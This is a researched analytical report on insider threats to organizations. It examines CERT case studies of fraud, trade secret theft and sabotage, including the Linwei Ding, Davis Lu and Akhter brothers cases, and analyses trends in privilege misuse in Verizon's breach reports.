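In *Testimony of Dr. Gregory E. Shannon* (2011), CERT's chief scientist told a congressional subcommittee that these crimes are hard for software to detect because malicious insiders typically perform "the same types of online actions they do every day". A program that looks for unusual commands will therefore find little.

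The low figures for software may also understate what it can do. Cummings and colleagues point out that technology may have stopped other frauds before they caused any damage, and the Secret Service would have had no file on those. In ACFE's survey, the frauds that automated monitoring detected had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for those uncovered by tips.

In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's security monitoring flagged the bribed support agents for opening customer data without a business need. The company dismissed them at once, but they had already copied the records.

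## Theft of trade secrets and other business information

Some insiders take product designs, source code or business plans to help their own careers, unlike the Coinbase agents, who copied customer records for someone else to exploit. Cappelli and colleagues examined 24 US cases from 1996 to 2007 in which insiders stole confidential information for a business advantage, such as getting a new job or starting a competing company. All 24 insiders were men, and about 71% held technical jobs as scientists, engineers or programmers. The rest worked in sales.

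### Who had access

Of these insiders, 88% had authorized access to the information when they took it, and only former employees lacked that access. The 88% includes only insiders whose access covered the stolen material, not everyone with an active account. The percentages imply the following counts.

| | Had authorized access to the information | Lacked it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 18 | 0 | 18 |
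| Former employees | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 21 | 3 | 24 |

All 18 current employees who stole information already had access to it, probably because engineers and salespeople mostly took material they worked with every day. In the fraud cases, about 14 current employees went beyond their own access. Some of those who stole information were surprised to learn they had committed a crime, and argued that they had created the information once and could create it again.

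Half of the former employees also had authorized access. One had returned to do extra work for his old employer and committed the theft using the access he was given for that work. Cappelli and colleagues do not explain why the other two had access. If their employers had merely forgotten to close their accounts, the two were not entitled to it. The share with entitled access is therefore between 79% (19 of 24) and 88% (21 of 24). Chance adds further uncertainty because there are so few cases. The 95% Wilson interval for 21 of 24 is 69% to 96%, so the underlying rate may be no higher than in fraud.

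Cappelli and colleagues also give no figure for how many of these insiders used their own login, although they give one for fraud. Some may therefore have used a coworker's account.

None of the 24 cases required the privileged access of a system or database administrator. CERT took this as evidence against the common fear that administrators will use their access to steal information. This evidence is limited because the underlying rate could be as high as 14% even with no such cases among 24, and administrators are probably better than most at hiding what they do.

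Current employees committed 18 of these thefts, and an employer had knowingly readmitted the person responsible for another, so revoking access promptly when insiders left could have stopped five at most. Even someone who has lost all access can sometimes get more information by recruiting former colleagues to steal it, as some insiders did after resigning.

### The weeks around resignation

Of these insiders, 95% resigned before or after the theft, and almost 70% of the thefts took place within three weeks of the resignation. Nearly 80% of the insiders had already accepted another job or started a competing company when they stole the information. Fewer than a third kept stealing for more than a month, half of them to supply a side business and half to supply a new employer.

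Insiders are most likely to have both a motive to steal information and access to it between deciding to leave and their last day at work. An engineer who plans to stay has little use for a private copy of the company's designs, and one who has left may no longer be able to get one.

An employer can use this pattern, but with difficulty. The 70% measures when thieves stole, not how many departing employees steal. Most people who resign presumably take nothing confidential, so an employer that investigated every resignation would mostly be investigating honest people. The employer also often learns about the resignation too late. Some of these insiders lied about their plans or hid that they had accepted another job. Once they give notice, the employer has to search back through its logs as well as watch what they do next.

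### Volume, destination and date

An engineer might open a design document to fix a fault, then open it again a month later to copy it for a competitor. A permission check would approve both requests, because the user, the action and the file are the same. It would also approve every request if the engineer opened 500 documents in one evening.

Other information could separate the two occasions:

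- The volume of files, compared with what the engineer normally opens, is in the access logs.
- The destination, such as a project server or a private email address, is in the email and transfer logs.
- The date matters in relation to the engineer's resignation, which the personnel department knows about.

Employees who copy many files or send them to a private address may have an innocent reason. They may be backing up a large project before moving to a new computer, or sending documents home to work on over the weekend. An innocent reason is less plausible when someone sends hundreds of design files to a private address a week before giving notice.

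Administrators or security staff caught 25% of the 24 thefts, or about six, while monitoring download or email logs. In the fraud cases, network monitoring exposed only one insider in 77. The difference is probably real despite the small numbers, because a fraudster can alter a record without moving any data, while someone who steals designs has to get them out of the organization.

People detected many of the other thefts. Customers alerted one company when a former insider tried to sell them products and services identical to the company's. Another company became suspicious when it saw a product strikingly similar to its own at a competitor's trade show booth. By then the competitor had the information. As in the fraud cases, the insider was usually identified afterward through system logs.

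### Fifty thefts with technical traces

CERT's 2011 technical report partly tests whether these patterns held in a larger collection. For this report, Hanley and colleagues started with 64 thefts of intellectual property and chose the 50 that had probably left traces for monitoring software to detect, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often such thefts leave traces. The sample also probably includes many of the 24 earlier cases, since CERT kept adding to the same collection.

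The researchers give no percentage for authorized access, so their report can't confirm or contradict the 88%, but the indirect evidence mostly fits it. Engineers and scientists committed 44% of the thefts, managers 18%, salespeople 14% and programmers 10%. At least 62% took place on the employer's premises.

The next table shows how the information left. The counts add up to more than 50 because some insiders used several methods.

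| Method | Cases | Share of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Work email | 15 | 30% |
| Removable media, such as CDs and thumb drives | 15 | 30% |
| Remote access to the employer's network | 14 | 28% |
| Laptop taken from the workplace | 10 | 20% |
| Printed documents or other physical removal | 4 | 8% |
| File transfer from inside the network | 3 | 6% |

Most of these methods use ordinary office tools. The 15 insiders who used email sent the material from their own work accounts, either to themselves or directly to a competitor. One had asked his superiors for confidential data on product costs and materials. Two months later he accepted a job with a competitor. His employer warned him not to share its information, but he emailed some to two of his new supervisors before he started. Tighter permissions on the original files would not have helped, because his superiors had given him the data.

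It is harder to tell whether insiders who stole information remotely still had legitimate access. After their contracts ended, two software developers used remote access that the company had failed to close to download source code they claimed to own. Hanley and colleagues found several cases in which departed insiders used accounts that should have been closed. But many of the remote thefts happened just before the insider resigned or soon after they accepted a competitor's offer, when their access was probably still valid.

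In 47% of the cases where insiders took information by email, they also took it by another route, most often on a laptop. An employer that finds a suspicious email therefore has good reason to check the person's other activity.

In CERT's models of these thefts, most occur within 30 days of the insider's departure, close to the earlier three-week figure. Hanley and colleagues suggest monitoring people more closely once they give notice, and at least tracking email to competitors.

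Many similar incidents never reach CERT. In the 2010 *Cybersecurity Watch Survey*, which Hanley and colleagues cite, respondents reported handling 72% of insider events internally, without legal action or the police. An employer that catches someone with copied files may accept only a promise to delete them. Google initially did this with an engineer who later became the defendant in a major trade secrets case.

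### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software platform for the data centers in which Google trains large AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that his job authorized him to access confidential information about those data centers, including their hardware, software and AI models. Google had already restricted the relevant trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them, which is a form of least privilege.

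Narrower permissions might have kept some of the stolen files from Ding. His duties included writing software for graphics processors, which Google buys from another company, while some of the files described chips that Google designs itself. He would still have needed access to the software he was developing.

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied the contents of more than 1,000 Google files into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain data transfers, but according to the indictment, Ding's method helped him evade immediate detection. The new PDFs may have been harder for Google's monitoring system to recognize than the original documents.

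Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese technology start-up emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he was also running his own AI company in China, Zhisuan, and he did not tell Google about either company.

Google's monitoring did detect a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while in China. When a Google investigator questioned him on December 8, he said that he wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but didn't mention the 1,000 files he had taken earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

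Google discovered the main theft only after it learned, on about December 29, that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the earliest of which were 19 months old. Camera footage it reviewed also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. In some of CERT's cases, too, employers discovered the theft after hearing of a competing business.

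Ding's case also shows the limits of watching people only around their resignation, because his main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned. Even the December 2 upload came 24 days before his resignation and 34 days before his intended last day, just outside the periods in which CERT found most thefts. On December 8, Google knew that he had sent files to a personal account and had a good opportunity to search his earlier activity.

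By that point, withdrawing his access would not have recovered the files. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so he must have done this after signing the statement that he had destroyed them.

At Ding's trial, the defense argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stood. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially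 overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

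In his August ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding had copied files for almost a year from a company that logged its employees' file transfers. He needed little skill because his job already gave him access to the files.

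## Sabotage of computer systems

Most saboteurs no longer had the access that came with their jobs, unlike most insiders who committed fraud or stole trade secrets. They had often lost the job as well, and wanted revenge for it.

The sabotage volume of the *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 US incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which the insider mainly wanted to harm the organization or a particular person. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of them. IT and telecommunications organizations were the victims in 63%, which fits the large share of sabotage in the separate study of that sector.

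### Access at hiring and at the time of the attack

Employers gave 57% of these insiders system administrator access when they hired them, and gave another 33% some other privileged access. At the time of the attack, only 43% had authorized access to the system or network. In 31% of cases the employer had already disabled the insider's access, and in 26% the insider had left but the employer had not disabled their access.

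The 43% for sabotage is much lower than the comparable figures in CERT's 2009 analysis, which were over 75% for fraud and 88% for theft of business information. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the 43% represents 21 of the 49 insiders, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 57%.

Authorized access depended mostly on current employment. Current employees and contractors made up 41% of the insiders and former ones 59%, which almost matches the split between those with authorized access and those without. In one exception, a technician resigned but the company's owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later he used bogus accounts he had created to change all the company's administrative passwords and delete its billing system and two databases. He was entitled only to read his email, but a researcher recording just whether insiders had authorized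 access could count him as having it.

The change since hiring was greatest among the insiders hired as system administrators. The counts below assume a group of 26, which fits the published percentages.

| Administrator access at the time of the attack | Insiders | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Had left, and the employer had disabled the access | 10 | 38% |
| Had left, but the employer had not disabled it | 7 | 27% |
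| Still employed, with reduced access | 3 | 12% |
| Had left, but the employer let them keep limited access | 2 | 8% |
| Still legitimately held it | 4 | 15% |

The study may include too few saboteurs who still had their access, so it is not good evidence that administrators rarely sabotage systems while they still have full access. A working administrator who damages a system has a good chance of passing it off as a fault. Most of the attacks in the study were discovered only when a system failed or something in it looked wrong, and 76% of the insiders had tried to hide their identity, their actions or both.

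### Whose accounts the saboteurs used

Cappelli and colleagues' 2009 analysis covers 80 cases of sabotage from 1996 to 2007. Most of these insiders, too, were former employees without authorized access. The next table compares the insiders' methods with those in the 2005 study. The percentages overlap because some insiders used several accounts.

| Account used in the attack | 2005 study (49 incidents) | 2009 analysis (80 cases) |
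|---|---|---|
| The insider's own username and password | 30% | 30% |
| Any compromised account | 60% | 43% |
| Another person's username and password | 33% | 24% |
| An unauthorized "backdoor" account the insider had created | 20% | 16% |
| A shared administrator or similar group account | 15% | 23% |
| Another shared account, such as one for testing or training | 13% | 11% |

The 43% in this table is the share of insiders in the 2009 analysis who compromised an account. The share with authorized access in the 2005 study is also 43%, but only by coincidence. The two studies' matching 30% figures for insiders' own logins support each other less than they seem to, because the 80 cases in the 2009 analysis probably include most of the 49 in the 2005 study.

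Insiders used their own username and password in 85% of the fraud cases, but in only 30% of the sabotage cases. Even 30% overstates how many saboteurs were entitled to the access they used. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed, a contractor for Toyota, lost his job on the evening of August 23, 2012, and a few hours later an attack disabled several of Toyota's servers. Judge Boggs (2015) recounted in *USA v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* that Toyota traced the attack to his user account and his Toyota-owned laptop. The attack counts as use of his own username and password, although his right to use the account had ended with the job.

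In the 2005 study, between 4% and 43% of insiders used access they were entitled to, assuming the percentages cover the same cases. The upper limit is 43% because the other insiders had no authorized access. The share would be 4% if all of the 26% whose access stayed open after they left used their own logins, and nobody was entitled to use the shared accounts. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since some current administrators must have used shared accounts they were allowed to use.

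### What better account management could have stopped

As in the IT and telecommunications incidents, closing departing insiders' own accounts on time could have stopped only some of these attacks. It could have helped with the 26% who left with working access, but not with the 31% whose access the employer had already disabled.

A clerk who leaves may have only one account to close. An administrator may know the root password, the passwords for several shared accounts and those of a few coworkers, and may have created accounts that nobody else knows about. To shut a departing administrator out, the employer has to:

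- disable the administrator's own account and every remote connection into the network;
- change every shared password the administrator knew;
- have coworkers change any password the administrator might have learned;
- check all existing accounts against a list of current staff, and close any that have no known owner.

The last step matters because these accounts rarely show suspicious activity before an attack. In the 2005 study, there was no sign of it in 92% of the incidents that involved a compromised account. Cappelli and colleagues found that an audit could easily have detected some of the backdoor accounts, although insiders had concealed others well.

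One application developer lost his job in a round of layoffs just before Christmas. Three weeks later he got into the company's network remotely with a former coworker's username and password. He put pornographic images on its web pages and sent customers emails saying the site had been hacked, which included each customer's login details. The company investigated but did not identify him. About six weeks later he got in again, reset all the network passwords and changed 4,000 pricing records. Making staff change their passwords after the layoffs might have prevented both attacks.

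In most of these cases, the insider passed the permission check because its records were out of date or the insider had someone else's password. The check could have stopped many of them if the employer had managed accounts and passwords properly.

Better account management would have done little to stop saboteurs who were still employed. One lead developer of a critical application deliberately kept the only copy of its source code on his company laptop. After a demotion and a pay cut, he wiped the laptop. The company spent several months getting the code back from him and could not update the software in the meantime. He needed access to the code for his job, so the company's best protection would have been a copy that he could not delete.

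### Logic bombs

Some insiders who attacked after leaving had prepared while they still worked there. Cappelli and colleagues found that about 30% of the 80 saboteurs took technical steps beforehand, particularly when they expected to lose their jobs. They sabotaged backups, created backdoor accounts and planted logic bombs, which are pieces of code that do no damage until a particular date or condition is reached. Most of the logic bombs in CERT's cases would delete large amounts of data, but at least one would quietly disrupt the business six months after the insider's dismissal.

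The 2005 study opens with a system administrator at a defense manufacturer who was angry about his shrinking role. His attack had four stages:

1. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server.
2. He intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes.
3. He planted a logic bomb on the server.
4. After the company had dismissed him for mistreating his coworkers, the logic bomb deleted the only remaining copy of the software.

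The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 employees.

Whether such an attack counts as authorized depends on which moment the researcher looks at. The table applies the six access measures to an administrator who plants a logic bomb on a server he maintains and loses his job before it goes off.

| Access measure | When he plants the code | When the code does its damage |
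|---|---|---|
| Ever authorized | Yes | Yes |
| Active account | Yes | No |
| Authorized for the data or function | Yes | No |
| Own username and password | Yes | No, because he does not log in |
| Ordinary user commands only | No, because he writes a program | No |
| Normal duties | Partly, because he installs software for his job | No |

Three of the measures produce opposite results for the planting and the damage. A study that records access "at the time of the incident" could therefore classify the attack either way, depending on which of the two it uses to date the incident.

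However, the code may pass the permission check both when the administrator installs it and when it runs. At installation, the system checks his account, which is valid. When the code runs, the system checks the account it runs under. If that account belongs to the server itself, it can still delete files after the administrator has gone. Disabling his account would stop the code only if the code depended on that account.

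This could make the 43% misleading. Keeney and colleagues found technical preparation in 27% of their cases. If all of those insiders had valid access when they prepared but lost it before the attack, then 70% of saboteurs used valid access at some stage. The real figure must be lower, because some of the 27% were probably still employed when they attacked, and others may have prepared through accounts that weren't theirs. Even so, the gap between sabotage and other crimes is smaller if one considers the access insiders had when they first misused the system.

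In the 2005 study, insiders' planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, usually online, so employers have some chance of spotting it. Requiring a second person to review new code before it goes onto an important server would help against logic bombs in particular. At the defense manufacturer, keeping a set of the backup tapes out of the administrator's reach would also have helped.

### Davis Lu

Davis Lu was a software developer for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies the company as the power management firm Eaton. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and system access.

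By August 4, 2019, Davis Lu had introduced several kinds of malicious code. One crashed servers by starting new tasks in an endless loop until they ran out of capacity. Another deleted coworkers' profile files. He also wrote a "kill switch" that checked whether his account was enabled in Active Directory, the company's central directory of users, and would lock out everybody else if it was disabled. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

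Thirty-six days after the August crash, on September 9, the company told Lu to hand in his laptop and disabled his account. The kill switch then went off and affected thousands of users around the world. His sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Lu was an employee with a live account when he planted the code. The company had narrowed his access the year before, and he had searched online for ways to gain higher privileges, so his permissions may not have covered everything he changed. In *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio accused him of "using his position as a software developer" to run the code, which suggests that he relied at least partly on access that came with his job.

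Lu no longer had valid access when the kill switch went off, and he did not need it. Revoking access is the usual remedy for sabotage by former staff, but here it triggered the damage. If the company had disabled his account earlier, the lockout would only have happened sooner, so preventing it required finding the code first.

Researchers could also disagree about whether Lu was a current or former employee at that point. The Department of Justice reports that the company placed him on leave on September 9, but the same U.S. Attorney's Office reports in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* that the company terminated him that day. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment.

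A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of causing intentional damage to protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The offense depends on whether the insider had authority to cause the damage, so someone who was allowed to log in can still be convicted. A conviction therefore doesn't show whether the saboteur's access was valid, which matters for CERT's figures because court records are one of its main sources.

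### The Akhter brothers

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor in Washington, D.C., that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company learned of Sohaib's conviction, it fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The Department of Justice's January 2026 indictment describes what happened next almost minute by minute.

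| Approximate time | Event | State of the access |
|---|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company fires both brothers | It disables Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection, but Muneeb stays connected |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to get into the network | He fails because his access no longer works |
| 4:55 p.m. | Muneeb gets into the network and tells his brother he is still connected | His access works, but he is no longer entitled to it |
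| 4:56 to 5:52 p.m. | Muneeb deletes about 96 databases of government information | As at 4:55 |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive | He still has the laptop, but no right to the files |

Muneeb's access still worked when he made the deletions, but they do not count as use of entitled access because his right to use the network had ended a few minutes earlier. He belongs with the 26% of saboteurs in the 2005 study whose employers had not disabled their access. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment why the company cut off one brother and missed the other.

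The brothers no longer held their positions as federal contractors by the time of the deletions, but officials' descriptions of the case could easily mislead a researcher on this point. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, the acting head of its Criminal Division said that the brothers had "abused their positions as federal contractors to attack government databases".

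Cutting off Muneeb's connection at 4:50 would have prevented the deletions that followed, but it would not have helped if he had guessed what the meeting was about and started deleting at 4:40. Requiring a second person to approve the deletion of a government database could have protected the data in either case, provided that Muneeb couldn't disable the requirement and the second person wasn't his brother.

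Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States of America v. Sohaib Akhter* (2026) records that Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out while the judge was questioning him. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm.

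The password charge concerned something Sohaib did 17 days before the company fired him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Muneeb asked him for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission website, which their employer maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database and gave it to Muneeb, and someone then used it to get into the person's email account without permission.

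Sohaib's database search is a better example of misusing legitimately held access than the deletions. He still worked for the company, and prosecutors charged him with trafficking in the password, not with breaking into the database. Revoking access promptly could not have stopped him, but the company could have stored the passwords in a scrambled form that its staff could not read.

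## Privilege misuse in Verizon's breach reports

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the latest in a yearly series from the US telecommunications company, sorts security breaches of every kind by how they happened. Most of these breaches were by outsiders, whereas CERT's researchers started with known insiders and asked what access each had. One of Verizon's categories, Privilege Misuse, covers unapproved or malicious use of legitimate access. It made up 3% of breaches in the 2026 report, compared with 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024.

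The number of cases has barely changed, so the falling percentages don't show that insiders are abusing their access less each year. The 3% is a share of all breaches, including those by outsiders, so it doesn't show that insiders rarely abuse their access.

### How Verizon compiles the reports

Almost a hundred organizations, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces, give Verizon anonymized data. The Secret Service is one of them, so the reports are not entirely independent of CERT's work. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents. The 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025.

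Contributors describe cases in different ways, so Verizon's researchers code them all in a common scheme called VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing). A VERIS record lists who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what harm resulted. The researchers then group similar records into patterns such as Privilege Misuse, using machine learning models for much of the sorting.

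Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorized party is confirmed to have obtained data. The 2026 report covers 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625 were breaches. The 3% refers only to the breaches.

Verizon's definition of a breach excludes many of the crimes in CERT's collection. A payroll manager who pays an invented employee falsifies records, and a saboteur who deletes a database makes it unavailable, but neither necessarily discloses any data. Without disclosure, both would count as incidents but not as breaches.

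### What counts as privilege misuse

In VERIS, misuse means using the organization's resources or privileges in a way "contrary to that which was intended", while hacking means bypassing a system's security to gain access "without (or exceeding) authorization". These definitions roughly match the two verbs in CERT's definition of a malicious insider, who "exceeded or misused" their access.

Misuse takes several forms. In privilege abuse, people deliberately use their legitimate access for an improper purpose, usually to benefit themselves, as when a support agent sells customer records. In data mishandling, they send or store data in ways their employer forbids, often for convenience, as when an accountant emails a spreadsheet home to finish it over the weekend.

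Verizon also defines insiders more narrowly than CERT does. Its "internal" actors are current staff, including contractors and interns. Business partners have their own category, and former employees count as external, along with criminal gangs and foreign governments. The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to some of the earlier cases.

| Case | Type of actor | Data breach? | Privilege misuse? |
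|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase support agents who sold customer data | Internal or partner | Yes | Yes |
| Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files | Internal | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll manager who paid her husband | Internal | No | Yes, as an incident |
| Customer service representative who used his supervisor's password to alter bills | Internal | No | Doubtful, because he got around the limits on his own account |
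| Muneeb Akhter, who deleted databases after his dismissal | External | No | No |

North Korean workers who get remote jobs under stolen identities are harder to classify. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* discusses them under Privilege Misuse. Some stole source code and threatened to leak it unless the employer paid. The employer had given them valid accounts, so a permission check would have let them in. But the employer had meant to give that access to the person described in the application.

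Verizon estimates that these workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities, typically three to five each, which implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Most of the known activity involved collecting salaries, not stealing data. Some of the workers were among their employers' best new recruits.

### Why the share fell

Verizon reported 757 privilege misuse breaches in 2025 and 766 in 2026, so the count did not fall even though the share of breaches dropped from 7% to 3%. Multiplying those rounded percentages by the total number of breaches gives a misleading fall, from about 850 cases to 680.

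Rounding explains part of the discrepancy, since 766 of 22,625 is 3.4%. The rest comes from the 2025 figure. The cover of the 2025 report gave the share as 6%, which matches 757 of 12,195 breaches, and the 7% appears only in the 2026 report's figure for the previous year. Verizon's researchers sometimes reclassify old cases, as they did with some ransomware breaches in 2025, so they may have moved more cases into Privilege Misuse after publication. If the 7% is right and the total stayed the same, the 2025 data included between about 790 and 915 cases. The count would then have fallen by at most a sixth, while the share halved.

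The share fell mainly because the total rose by 86%, from 12,195 breaches to 22,625. System Intrusion, the pattern that covers complex attacks by outsiders, grew from about 6,500 breaches to 13,758 and accounted for roughly 70% of the increase. Ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, was present in 77% of System Intrusion breaches.

Some of that increase reflects how Verizon gathered its data. For the 2026 report, it added contributors and collected many more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns and the activity of ransomware groups. Verizon suggests that ransomware groups may have invented a significant share of the victims they publicize, since only about 9% of the typical group's publicized victims had paid. Any invented victims in the data would make privilege misuse look rarer than it is.

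Ransomware is also much easier to count. A ransomware group has to contact its victims and often names them publicly, whereas an employee who copies files for a new job tries to hide it. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of departing employees who had access to the most sensitive data. Such reviews uncovered many breaches in its dataset. Employers that don't do them may never learn about similar cases, so 3% is probably too low as a share of all breaches that occur.

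The trend is quite different for incidents than for breaches. Privilege misuse accounted for 825 of 22,052 incidents (3.7%) in the 2025 report and 1,141 of 31,861 (3.6%) in the 2026 report. Misuse incidents rose by 38%, about as fast as incidents overall. Most of the additional misuse incidents had no confirmed data disclosure, so they did not count as breaches.

The number of cases is not a reliable measure of insiders' behavior either. Verizon attributes some of the decline in the share to changes in its contributors and in how well they can detect and report malicious insiders. If a contributor that specializes in insider cases leaves, the count falls even if employees behave as before. The figures therefore don't show whether privilege misuse is becoming more or less common, despite the fall in its share from 7% to 3%.

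### The share of insider breaches

About 3% of all breaches in 2026 involved privilege misuse. The share is much higher among breaches by insiders, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

Verizon found internal actors in 12% of breaches and privilege misuse in 3%. If insiders were responsible for all the misuse, as they were in practically every case in 2026, then a quarter of insider breaches involved misuse, or about 28% using the unrounded 3.4%.

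Out of every 1,000 breaches in the 2026 report:

- about 880 involved only people outside the organization's staff;
- about 77 were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet;
- about 34 were privilege misuse;
- about nine were other breaches involving insiders, such as lost laptops.

Most insider breaches are therefore accidents. A headline that "12% of breaches are caused by insiders" says little about how many employees steal data.

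The next table shows the same calculation for all three reports. The 2024 total comes from ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR* (2024), and that year's number of misuse cases is an estimate based on the 8% share.

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 10,626 | 12,195 | 22,625 |
| Privilege misuse breaches | about 850 | 757 | 766 |
| Misuse as a share of all breaches | 8% | 6%, later given as 7% | 3% |
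| Breaches with an internal actor | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| Misuse as a share of insider breaches | about 23% | about 31% | about 28% |

The 18% for 2025 matches Verizon's count of 2,199 internal breaches among the 12,063 in which the type of actor was known. Business partners committed about a tenth of the misuse in 2025, so that year's calculation leaves them out. The usual figure for 2024, 35%, is consistent with that year's shares for mistakes (25%) and privilege misuse (8%), since insiders commit nearly all of both.

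Privilege misuse fell as a share of all breaches, but it did not fall steadily as a share of insider breaches. That share rose between 2024 and 2025 because mistakes dropped from 25% of breaches to 12%, leaving misuse as a larger part of the insider total. Verizon thinks the drop was probably due to a change in contributors, so the rise does not mean that employees became more dishonest.

The effect of reporting is even clearer across regions. In a press release about the 2025 report, Verizon (2025) said that 29% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa came from inside the organization, compared with 1% in Asia and the Pacific. In the 2026 report, the shares were 20% and 1%. Differences in disclosure laws and in who supplies the data are a more likely explanation for so large a gap than differences in how careful and honest employees are.

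### Motives and the data taken

The motives for privilege misuse appear to have changed sharply between the two latest reports. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a case can have more than one motive.

| Motive in privilege misuse breaches | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Financial gain | 89% | 33% |
| Convenience | 2% | 60% |
| Espionage | 10% | 4% |
| Grudge | 5% | 4% |
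| Fun | 2% | 2% |

Verizon gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. The employee knowingly breaks a rule and causes a breach, but does not mean to harm anyone. If the 60% applies to all 766 cases, the motive was convenience in about 460 and money, revenge or something else in only about 300. Misuse for reasons other than convenience would then be a little over 1% of all breaches.

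That estimate is shaky because the motive is often unknown, and Verizon's researchers leave unknown values out of their percentages. In the 2025 report, they knew the motive in only 103 of the 757 cases. One new contributor that records many policy violations could account for much of the change.

Even so, the category mixes two groups that would need different treatment. A permission check would let both through. An approved way to work from home could remove the reason for many of the convenience cases, but it would not stop an engineer who is taking designs to a competitor.

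Personal data was involved in 60% of the 2026 misuse breaches, secrets in 27%, internal material such as emails and plans in 25%, and other types of data in 35%. Financially motivated insiders often took data to a new employer or used it to start a competing business, as in CERT's cases of trade secret theft.

Ordinary users were responsible for 54% of the 89 misuse breaches in which Verizon knew the person's job. The rest included developers, system administrators and managers. In 2025, system administrators had been about as common as ordinary users. But only 91 cases were known that year, so a few contributors could easily have produced the difference between the two years.

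In the 2025 report, insiders most often got at the data through the office network, and in about a quarter of cases they connected remotely. Verizon describes them as sitting in their usual places while copying data "they have been granted access to". This is consistent with CERT's fraud cases, in which few insiders needed technical skill.

Generative AI tools have given employees another convenient way to break the rules. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users did so through accounts their employer did not control. In data from leak-detection software, unauthorized use of AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action. Employees most often submitted source code. These figures come from a separate dataset, so they don't show how many of the 766 breaches involved AI.

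### The industries most affected

Public administration is the only industry Verizon profiles in which Privilege Misuse was among the three most common patterns. Internal actors were involved in 44% of the sector's 2,410 breaches, and mistakes accounted for 31%. That leaves about 13% for misuse, or roughly 310 breaches. If this estimate is right, government bodies suffered about 40% of the privilege misuse breaches in the report.

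Most of the misuse in public administration was data mishandling (82%) rather than theft for personal gain. Privilege abuse accounted for 18%, which would be about 56 breaches. The split may differ in other industries, where employers have less reason to report an employee who merely broke a data-handling rule.

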